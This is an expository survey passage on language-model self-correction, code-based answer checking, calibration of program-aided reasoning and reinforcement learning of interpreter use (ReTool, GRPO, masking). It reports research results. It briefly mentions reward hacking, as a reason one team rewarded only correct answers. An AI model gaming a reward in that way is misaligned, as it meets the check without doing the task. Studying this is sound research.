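Letting the model decide can give much worse results. Gou and colleagues quote results for Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), in which the model revises its program without feedback from an interpreter and stops when it judges the code correct. On GSM8K, Self-Refine lowered the score of Codex with PAL from 71.3% to 26.7%, while an oracle version raised it to 76.2%.

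### Can models correct themselves without feedback?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside information. In their experiments, a model answered a question in text, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

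| Model | First answer | After two rounds | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | – |

Every model got worse without the oracle. All models except GPT-3.5 were tested on 200 questions, so GPT-4 got 13 fewer right and GPT-4 Turbo only 3 fewer. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that dataset often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it toward another option.

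"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" attributes the gains in earlier papers to flaws in their experiments. Some used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Others gave self-correction more computation than the baseline. One such method has three copies of ChatGPT debate a question. When both methods used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%.

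A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. One task from the Self-Refine paper asks for text that uses 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. With that prompt, self-correction raised the share of the given words that GPT-3.5 used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the words in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of them, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

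The point about computation applies to CRITIC too, since Gou and colleagues compared it with voting on factual questions but not on math. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, voting over three text solutions raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%, about as much as CRITIC gained with up to four rounds of critique and rewriting.

Huang and colleagues recommend using outside feedback for revision where it is available, and cite CRITIC as an example.

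### Why planning is different

Two years later, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains without outside feedback. Its main test was Blocksworld, in which a hand has to rearrange blocks into a target arrangement and can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing lies on top of the block. An October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, judged it and tried again with its earlier failures in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

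On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote over five critiques of each plan raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% that the model reached with an oracle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

The critique prompt tells the model to go through the plan action by action, looking up each action's preconditions, checking that they hold, and then writing out the new state of the blocks. Bohnet and colleagues tested problems with three to seven blocks, removing parts of this prompt one after another. Without any critique, accuracy was about 56%.

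| Critique prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules and three-step procedure | 79.5 |
| Without the rules | 74.4 |
| Without the three-step procedure as well | 64.0 |
| Without the instruction to verify each action as well | 57.5 |

Removing the rules lowered the score by only about 5 points, perhaps because the model had already learned how Blocksworld works. Removing the instructions to check every action as well eliminated almost all of the gain. The prompt then contained only a request for a careful evaluation, much like the prompts that Huang and colleagues tested.

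The two papers are therefore compatible. Blocksworld has a complete set of rules, so the model can check each step of a plan much as an interpreter runs a program. A word problem has no such rules. The bakery problem doesn't list the legal operations on returned loaves, so a model that misreads the question when solving it can easily misread it again when checking. When the critic made a mistake in Blocksworld, it usually accepted a wrong plan. It rarely rejected a correct one, so revision did little harm. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

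Bohnet and colleagues' results have limits as well. The method made about six model calls per problem, compared with one for the baseline. On a harder version of a navigation task, accuracy rose only from 39.7% to 43.5%, which is within the margin of error. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

The question remained open in 2026. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and argues that the effect depends on the task. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) calls such methods brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites work from 2025 that distinguishes keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones, as the counts of CRITIC's 41 spoiled and 117 fixed answers do. It also describes newer methods, such as SCoRe, that train models to correct themselves instead of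 relying on a prompt.

### Debugging with unit tests

Running a program can give much stronger feedback when the expected output is already known. A unit test pairs an input with its expected output, so it can reveal a logic error that raises no error message. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used such tests in a loop like CRITIC's. The model writes a program, explains it line by line, receives the test results and revises the code. The explanation step imitates rubber duck debugging, in which programmers find mistakes by explaining their code to a toy duck.

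They tested the method on translating C++ functions into Python (TransCoder) and on short Python exercises (MBPP). The table gives accuracy in percent. The model explains its code in both debugging columns.

| Benchmark | Model | First program | Debugging, tests not run | Debugging, tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| TransCoder | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
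| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

Running the tests accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-4 gained 13.1 points on TransCoder with test results and 0.7 without them. However, TransCoder is close to the oracle setting because the model has access to all ten tests for each function and revises only programs that fail one. MBPP is a fairer evaluation because the model has access to only one of three tests and must pass all three, and gains there were still 6.6 to 8.4 points.

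The third benchmark, Spider, consists of database query tasks which, like math problems, come without unit tests. One example in the prompt asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. The first query finds customers with either status. The second looks for a single order with both, which is impossible, and returns an empty table. The third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those in both. With this kind of feedback, Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-3.5 gained only 1.1 points and GPT-4 0.4.

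### Checks that the model writes itself

Most math problems come without tests, so a model has to write its own. Song, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ProgCo*, had the model write a checking program from the question before it saw any proposed answer. One question asks for the original price of a book that costs $19.50 after a 25% discount. The check takes a proposed price, applies the discount and compares the result with $19.50, so $26 passes.

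The model goes through the code of this check and works out what it would return, without running it in an interpreter. The check can therefore include steps that Python could not run, such as a function that decides whether a text has the form of a letter. If the answer fails, the model revises it, compares the old and new versions, and solves the problem again using what it learned from the comparison. It also revises the check, which may be wrong. GPT-4 Code Interpreter, described in later sections, does execute its checks.

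With up to three rounds of criticism and rewriting, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 44.2% on 500 questions from MATH. Simply asking it to reflect on its answer lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 71.8%. GPT-4o improved less, from 95.1% to 95.8% on GSM8K and from 77.2% to 80.0% on MATH.

Comparing the versions protects correct answers from faulty checks. Without this comparison, the model replaced 35.2% of the correct answers that its check had rejected with wrong ones, compared with 15.4% when it made the comparison, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 79.1%. Running the harder calculations in real Python added only 0.4 points on MATH for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for GPT-4o.

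ProgCo with up to five rounds did about as well as a vote over ten solutions, which reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH. Song and colleagues point out that ProgCo needed only about 1.2 rounds of revision on average, but each round takes several model calls to run the check, revise the answer and revise the check. By a rough count, ProgCo makes about eleven calls per question, so it probably takes at least as much computation as the vote.

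### Repairing code with newer models

Newer models still gain from repairing their code, mostly in the first round. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The first repair added 9.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4 for Qwen3, which had solved more problems before any repair. Two rounds brought most of the benefit, and Gou and colleagues also found that two or three rounds were usually enough for CRITIC.

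Olausson and colleagues (2024) found that sampling more programs from scratch can beat repairing one for the same amount of computation, according to *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small code models. Repair seems to be at the greatest disadvantage in models with fewer than a few billion parameters.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) considers the evidence for repair with execution feedback strong, but warns that tests models write for themselves are noisy and tend to share the code's mistakes. In the dance-class problem, a model that takes both percentages from the whole class would write a program that returns 55 and a test that expects 55.

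## GPT-4 Code Interpreter: checking an answer with more code

CRITIC used a script to run each program and put the output into a new prompt. In 2023, OpenAI built this step into ChatGPT with the Code Interpreter feature, which let GPT-4 run Python at any point while writing an answer and use the output in the rest of it. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, 'Your Personal Data Analyst'* (2023) reports that OpenAI released the feature as an alpha version in March and as a beta for subscribers in July.

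The code ran in a sandbox behind a firewall. The session lasted as long as the conversation, so later blocks of code could use variables from earlier ones. GPT-4 could calculate one quantity, reason about it in text and decide what to calculate next, whereas PAL never returned a program's output to the model. Researchers call this pattern tool-integrated reasoning, and developers have since trained models to do it. It is now an ordinary product feature. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, OpenAI charges $0.03 for a session in its smallest container, and Anthropic and Google offer equivalent sandboxes.

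### Four instructions for one model

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helped on MATH in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. They changed only the instruction about using code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Use no code | 60.80 | – |
| Use code only once | 67.58 | 6.78 |
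| No restriction | 69.69 | 2.11 |
| Check the answer with code | 73.54 | 3.85 |

Allowing a single block of code, which works much like PAL, produced about three-quarters of the gain from unrestricted use. The 2023 preprint gives the single-block gain as 6.9 points. The model occasionally ran code on the hardest problems even when told not to, so its true score without code is probably a little below 60.8%.

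Zhou and colleagues also compare GPT-4 Code Interpreter with OpenAI's reported score of 42.2% for GPT-4. With unrestricted use of code, it scored 27.5 points higher. But it scored 60.8% with code forbidden, so running code explains only about 9 of those points. A newer version of GPT-4 or a different prompt may explain the rest.

One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two positive integers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and whose least common multiple is 126. The product of the two numbers must be 6 × 126 = 756. Without code, the model listed pairs with that product and chose 21 and 36, for a sum of 57. With one block of code, it chose 27 and 28, for a sum of 55. Neither pair has a greatest common divisor of 6. With unrestricted code, the model calculated 756, noted in text that both numbers had to be multiples of 6, and only then searched for pairs. It found 18 and 42, for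 the correct sum of 60. The search was still flawed, because it tested only whether the first number of each pair was a multiple of 6. It therefore accepted 12 and 63, but this didn't affect the answer because their sum is larger.

The model can also change its method after an absurd result. In another problem, a bus passes every 20 minutes from 5:13 a.m., and Jerry arrives at 8:35. The first program returned a wait of −311 minutes, and two revised versions returned 331. The model rejected all three results, switched to a simpler method and got the right answer, 18 minutes. The errors were detectable because a wait cannot be negative or longer than 20 minutes. A wrong answer of 2, the number of minutes since the last bus, would have looked plausible.

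### A check with three outcomes

The fourth instruction tells the model to solve the problem with code in small steps, and then to "verify it using code interpreter by yourself". Zhou and colleagues call this code-based self-verification. What happens next depends on the result of the check:

- **True:** the model gives its answer.
- **False:** the model writes a new solution and checks that one, and so on until a check succeeds.
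- **Uncertain:** the model has found no good way to check the answer and gives it anyway.

In practice, the model sometimes stops after a false result without checking again.

One problem is to find the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000/x⁴ is less than 1. Without a check, the model calculated the fourth root of 100,000,000 and answered 100. When told to check, it put 100 into the inequality. The fraction equals 1, so Python returned False, and the model tried 101, which passed.

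Asking for a check in text gave 69.29% accuracy, slightly less than asking for no check. In one example, the model had to sum 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 from n = 8 to n = 23. It used a wrong formula and got 302,064. In its check, it wrote that it could not add the terms without a calculator, reviewed the formula in words and concluded that it was correct. A short Python loop would have returned the correct sum, 327,680.

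The gain from checking with code was 8.4 points in number theory, 6.7 in counting and probability, and 0.6 in geometry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gain in geometry was small because the problems often require understanding a diagram. Another reason may be that a program can easily test whether one number divides another, while a fact about a figure first has to be turned into coordinates or equations.

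### Weighting votes by the result of the check

Self-consistency counts every sampled solution equally. Zhou and colleagues instead gave a vote a weight of 1 if the check returned true, 0.5 if it was uncertain and 0.2 if it returned false. The score of an answer is the sum of its weights:

score = 1 × (true votes) + 0.5 × (uncertain votes) + 0.2 × (false votes)

Suppose five samples for the problem about the two integers came out as follows. The samples are invented.

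| Sample | Answer | Check | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | Uncertain | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57 | False | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57 | False | 0.2 |
| 4 | 60 | True | 1.0 |
| 5 | 60 | Uncertain | 0.5 |

A simple majority vote picks 57, by three votes to two. With the weights, 57 scores 0.9 and 60 scores 1.5, so the weighted vote picks the correct answer, 60.

The weights match how reliable the checks are. Among answers marked true or false, 95.88% of those marked true were correct, but only 79.11% of the correct answers were marked true. The model therefore rejected about a fifth of these correct answers, which is a reason to give false votes a small weight instead of none. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the order and gave false votes the most weight, the method did worse than a plain majority vote.

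### From 53.9% to 84.3%

With 16 samples per problem and the weighted vote, the model reached 84.32% on MATH. The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' preprint presents this as a rise from 53.9%, the score of an earlier system that used GPT-4 with a different prompting method and no code. The 30.4-point rise breaks down as follows.

| Step | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-4 system, no code | 53.90 | – |
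| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, code forbidden | 60.80 | 6.90 |
| Unrestricted code | 69.69 | 8.89 |
| Check with code | 73.54 | 3.85 |
| Plain vote over 16 samples | 83.54 | 10.00 |
| Weighted vote | 84.32 | 0.78 |

Voting brought the largest gain, and the order in which voting and checking were added hardly mattered. Voting required 16 solutions per problem instead of one. A plain vote without checking raised the score from 69.69% to 79.88%, and checking then added 3.66 points. Weighting the votes added less than a point. The preprint's main results left out the vote without checking, which made the combined method look better than it was. The published version includes it.

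On GSM8K, where the model already scored 92.9%, checking raised accuracy to 94.5%, and a weighted vote over five samples raised it to 97.0%. The instruction also helped a much weaker model, CodeLlama 34B, which improved from 28.96% to 37.60% on GSM8K and from 9.12% to 13.36% on MATH.

### What a check can establish

Zhou and colleagues sorted 50 of the model's checks by type. In half of them, the model substituted the answer back into the problem. In 22% it solved the problem again by another method, in 18% it went over each part of the solution, and in 10% it compared the answer with a numerical approximation.

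Substitution works well when the problem states a condition that the answer must meet. In one example, the model had to solve 3²ˣ + 19 = 10ˣ with a single block of code. It called a numerical solver, got about 1.002, and answered 1.00. Putting 1 into the equation gives 28 on the left and 10 on the right, so the answer is wrong. The correct answer, 2, gives 100 on both sides.

However, substitution cannot show that an answer is complete or the smallest possible. In the inequality problem, 150 would pass the same check as 101, so the program also has to confirm that 100 fails. Another problem asks for the sum of all positive integers r whose least common multiple with 700 is 7,000. The possible values are 1,000 and 7,000, but a solution that found only one of them would still pass a substitution check.

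Testing a small case can expose a wrong formula. In its text check, the model approved n⁴ + 2n³ + 2n² + n as the sum of the first n terms. At n = 1 this gives 6, but the first term is 15. A formula that passes such a test can still fail for larger numbers. Approximations can also be inconclusive. For an infinite sum whose exact value is −π/4, or about −0.785, the model added the first 10,000 terms, which come to about −0.775. Whether this confirms the answer depends on how much error the check allows.

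These checks don't help if the model repeats its misunderstanding in the checking code. In the problem about the two integers, the wrong answer of 57 would pass a check that only multiplies 21 by 36 and compares the result with 756. The check would have to calculate the greatest common divisor to find the mistake.

An angle problem from the paper shows this more clearly. The model had to find the angle at B in triangle ABC. The correct answer is 120°, but reversing one of the two directions from B gives 60°. In a correct solution, the model checked 120° by putting it back into the formula it had just used. This tests only the arithmetic, so 60° would also have passed if the model had used the wrong direction. Another sample got 60° and checked it with a different formula, which returned False. The model then concluded that the check was wrong and kept its answer.

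Errors of this kind seem common. In a random sample of 100 MATH problems, the model's reasoning before the check was wrong in 19. The check was sound in 7 of these and wrong in the other 12. The check was also wrong for 5 of the 81 correct solutions.

### Code checks since 2025

Newer systems build the check into more of the solution. *AMTFV* (2026) pauses a model in the middle of verifying an answer so that a tool can do the algebra. In its example, a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The tool simplifies

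c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6)

to c. The result should be zero, so the answer is wrong (the correct total is 9c + 6). But the model wrote the first part of this expression from its own reading of the story. If it had read that Kevin buys four bars, the difference would have been zero and the wrong answer would have passed.

Code checks are especially useful for small models. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found in *T1* that a Llama model with one billion parameters became much worse at checking sums as the number of terms grew, and that letting it write code largely fixed this. Their method discards solutions that fail a code check, then uses a trained scorer to choose among the rest. With many samples per problem, the one-billion-parameter model beat an eight-billion-parameter model given one sample per problem on MATH.

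The larger model was Llama 3.1 8B, apparently without the extra samples, so the comparison favors the smaller one.

Writing a good check can be as hard as solving the problem. *MathConstruct* (2025) tests models on problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, and in early trials models could not write correct checking programs for them. With checkers written by the researchers, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 60.54% to 66.94%. That 6.4-point gain is an upper limit on what the model could have gained by writing its own checks.

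Models also write worse checks after seeing a proposed solution. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that every model tested wrote much less effective test cases when the prompt included a solution that might be wrong, even when the prompt warned against relying on it. The same condition holds in code-based self-verification, where the model writes its check right after its own solution. ProgCo avoids this by having the model write its check before it sees an answer.

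On programming tasks, a model's own tests can overstate how often its code is correct. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), solutions passed up to 40% more often on tests whose inputs and expected outputs the same model had written than on the real tests. The excess was at most 5% when the model supplied only random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, so wrong expected outputs seem to matter more than the choice of inputs. The self-written tests still caught some errors.

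*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example from engineering simulation. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used that interpretation in both its program and its tests. The program passed all of those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

A model may judge another model's answers better than its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The judges did not use code, but the same bias could affect a program that a model writes to check its own answer.

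### Confidence in program-aided answers

Agreement among sampled answers, like a check, is a sign of whether an answer is right, and it seems to be a more reliable sign for program-aided answers than for chain-of-thought ones. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, compared the calibration of PAL and chain-of-thought. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 60 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.6 are correct. They sampled ten solutions per question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence.

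They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and half are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The table shows the error for two of the four models, and lower is better.

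| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo, CoT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL | Llama 2 70B, CoT | Llama 2 70B, PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Object Counting | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Date | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Repeat Copy | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

PAL had lower calibration error in 15 of 20 comparisons, including all ten with OpenAI models but only five of ten with Llama models. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the advantage. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly less accurate with PAL than with chain-of-thought (82.4% against 84.0%) but better calibrated. After controlling for accuracy, PAL lowered calibration error by about 0.10 for the OpenAI models and had no significant effect for the Llama models.

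Kabra and colleagues think this is because programs vary less than text. Most PAL solutions define the values, calculate and return a result, so correct solutions tend to look alike and agree. But too little variety also hurts, because samples that repeat the same misreading look like strong agreement. When they lowered the sampling temperature for Llama 2 70B to 0.1, its samples on GSM8K became nearly identical, and PAL's calibration error rose to 0.257 while its accuracy was only 58.4%.

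Models can also state their confidence directly. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was in its wrong answers, with and without tools. On AIME 2024, its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.968 without tools and 0.868 after training to use a code interpreter. Web search had the opposite effect, raising it from 0.879 to 0.948 on one set of factual questions. The researchers suggest this is because code can fail with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something.

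A confidence of 0.868 in wrong answers is still far too high for a model that solved only 18.2% of the problems. Xuan and colleagues then added a training reward for accurate confidence, which lowered the calibration error from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on the easier MATH-500.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to its code to decide whether the model should rely on the output. It found that models write code with noticeably lower confidence when the reasoning before it is incomplete or wrong. The method takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a code block and compares it with a threshold.

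## Training models to reason with an interpreter

A prompt can bring out only what a model can already do, and small models often gain little from a prompt that just offers them an interpreter. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on five sets of competition problems. The model averaged 65.0% in text alone and 62.6% when the prompt told it to use Python. Researchers have therefore trained models to use the interpreter, at first on example solutions and later by reinforcement learning. Most of the published evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because companies such as OpenAI have not disclosed how they train their own.

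### Learning from example solutions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token of an example solution more probable. In 2023, ToRA and MathCoder used this method on solutions that alternate between text, code and the code's output. ToRA has the same lead author as CRITIC, and most of MathCoder's authors also worked on the study of GPT-4 Code Interpreter. Hwang and colleagues credit the two systems with introducing tool-integrated reasoning.

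Fine-tuning needs thousands of such solutions, and people rarely write them, so researchers have a stronger model produce them. For *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite long text solutions, replacing the heavy calculations with code and the output it expected the code to return. They then cleaned the results in stages and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 examples after each stage. With the raw examples, the model scored 35.3% on AIME 2024. Repairing the format raised the score to 47.4%, replacing code that failed to run raised it to 52.8%, and replacing DeepSeek's predicted output with real output raised it to 56.3%. Adding examples in which a program fails and the model repairs it raised the score to 58.6%.

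A model trained this way imitates the examples, so it doesn't learn whether running code at some other point would have worked better. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReTool* that such models often misuse tools on unfamiliar problems. Reinforcement learning lets the model try its own solutions and learn from which ones succeed.

### One attempt, step by step

The AIME problem in the table of benchmarks asks for the sum of the bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. An attempt could go as follows.

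1. The model writes some reasoning in text, such as the two expressions above.
2. It writes a program between two markers that set code apart from text:

```
for b in range(10, 1000):
    if (9*b + 7) % (b + 7) == 0:
        print(b)
```

3. When the closing marker appears, the training software pauses the model and sends the program to a sandbox.
4. The software inserts the output, 21 and 49, into the model's text between another pair of markers. If the program had crashed, it would insert the error message.
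5. The model continues from there. It can write more code or finish, in this case with 21 + 49 = 70.
6. A simple rule compares the final answer with the known one. ReTool gives a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

The reward covers the whole attempt, so it does not show which line was good or bad. The training works this out statistically, by comparing many attempts. In a common method called GRPO, which Hwang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an advantage A:

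A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Both teams therefore filter out problems that the model always solves, and Luo and colleagues also filter out those it always fails.

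One lucky attempt should not change the model too much. The training therefore maximizes, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ) · A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between two limits, often 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a correct attempt that had a probability of 0.5 then earns nothing more once it passes 0.6. ReTool uses an older method, PPO, which has the same limits but calculates the advantage differently.

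### Leaving the interpreter's output out of the loss

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which normally counts every token. In the example, the interpreter, not the model, wrote "21" and "49". If the loss counted these tokens, a correct answer would train the model to predict its program's output, even though the interpreter is there to compute it. A wrong answer would train the model away from tokens it didn't write. Researchers therefore mask the interpreter's output, so the model reads it but the loss skips it.

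The reported benefit of masking interpreter output is mainly stability. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, found that masking made training much less likely to collapse during reinforcement learning. The evidence for masking in supervised fine-tuning is mixed. Luo and colleagues gained 1.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 on AIME 2025 by adding it, while Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference and left the output unmasked.

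Training a model on text it did not write is sometimes worthwhile. Nie, Wang and Liu (2026), in *From Collaboration to Capability*, let a small model ask larger ones for reasoning and code while it solved problems. They trained it on the larger models' replies as well as its own text, but masked Python's output. A small model can learn to write a larger model's derivation, but it should still get the results of its code from Python. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% with the larger models' help and 37.7% without it. After a further stage of training on successful collaborations, it scored 44.2% alone.

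### Why the training is unstable

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, describe three causes of unstable training with an interpreter.

The first problem is a poorly defined boundary between model and interpreter. Many systems run code only when the model writes a special marker after it, so a finished program without the marker never runs. Bai and colleagues instead run the code as soon as a complete code block appears.

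Another cause is that the interpreter's output interrupts the model with text unlike its own writing, and these interruptions add up as the model uses more code. Masking reduces the problem. Bai and colleagues also drop the entropy bonus, a common extra reward for spreading probability over many possible tokens, because added randomness makes the feedback noisier.

The third cause is a fixed limit on the number of programs per attempt. The model soon settles on one routine that earns rewards within the limit and stops trying others. Bai and colleagues raise the limit from two programs to four during training. They also remove a penalty for moving away from the original model and allow larger increases in a token's probability. Hwang and colleagues allow increases up to a factor of 1.28 instead of 1.2, so a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.64 before further increases stop improving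 the training objective.

Luo and colleagues allow far more code. Their limit starts at 48 programs per attempt and rises to 72 and then 96 when more than a tenth of attempts reach it. Early in training, attempts averaged about 24,000 tokens and 27 programs. At that scale, one slow attempt can hold up a whole batch. Spreading the programs over many sandboxes cut the delay per call from 175 seconds to 1.2.

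Researchers also disagree about whether to reward anything besides the answer. Feng and colleagues reward only the answer, because a bonus for code that runs could lead to reward hacking. Li and colleagues subtract 0.1 when every program in an attempt fails, which raised the best score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 37.9% to 43.1%. A penalty of 0.5 hurt performance, probably because it discouraged the model from trying code at all. Luo and colleagues add 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer that used code, plus 0.01 for each program. This rewards writing more programs, although they describe it as a reward for efficiency, and the average number of programs rose from 27 to 31 during training.

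### ReTool

ReTool's training has two stages. Feng and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long text solutions in which a model had replaced the hand calculations with code and the code's output. They kept only solutions with the right final answer. They then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with the procedure above. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 runs. The comparison model, which had no interpreter, went through the same two stages using only text.

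| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Example solutions only, with interpreter | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Both stages, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Both stages, with interpreter (ReTool) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Reinforcement learning with the interpreter raised the AIME 2024 score by 26 percentage points over training on examples alone. The text-only version finished 27 points behind the interpreter version, even after 1,080 steps, a gap of about eight problems on a 30-problem exam. On AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems, the interpreter version led by 12.6 points, or about four problems.

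During training, the share of the model's answers that contained code also rose to almost 98%, its programs became nearly five times as long, and it began writing them earlier in the solution. The average solution shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because short programs replaced long written calculations. Feng and colleagues say that the model learned when to use the interpreter, but because it used code in nearly every answer, it learned very little about when not to. AIME problems may give it few reasons to avoid code.

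The 2026 version of *ReTool* also tracks how often the model corrected its own code. Feng and colleagues counted corrections by looking for words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. In one case, a program crashed because it called an undefined function. The model wrote "Oops", noted that the functions had to be defined in the same place, and fixed the program, although the researchers had given it no examples of such corrections. Corrections peaked early in training and became rarer as the model's first programs improved.

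ReTool's gain depends on the starting model. Feng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasoned at length in text, and reported 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues list the same DeepSeek model without tools at 72.9% and 59.0%, so ReTool brought no improvement to a model that was already good at long reasoning. Feng and colleagues compare their results with those of OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 44.6% and 37.9%. Some of ReTool's 27-point gain on the weaker model may have come from reasoning skills that the text-only version had not yet acquired.

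Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained two versions on the same 20,000 problems, one with text solutions and one with code.

| Training | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2024, code | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2025, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example solutions | 57.1 | 60.5 | 49.2 | 53.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 76.2 | 57.5 | 67.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the model scored 7.5 and 10 points higher with an interpreter than without one, well below ReTool's 27-point advantage on AIME 2024. The version with code needed about 400 training steps and the text version about 1,600, a ratio similar to ReTool's. So an interpreter seems to make training faster in both cases, and the final gain depends on how well the model can already reason.

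### Solving more problems with shorter solutions

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the measures described above and reached 42.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.9% for ToRL, an earlier system of the same size. They then examined what the interpreter had changed, using a measure called PASS@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

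1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model solves a problem one time in ten, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. With a large k, the measure shows which problems the model can solve at all, even if only rarely.

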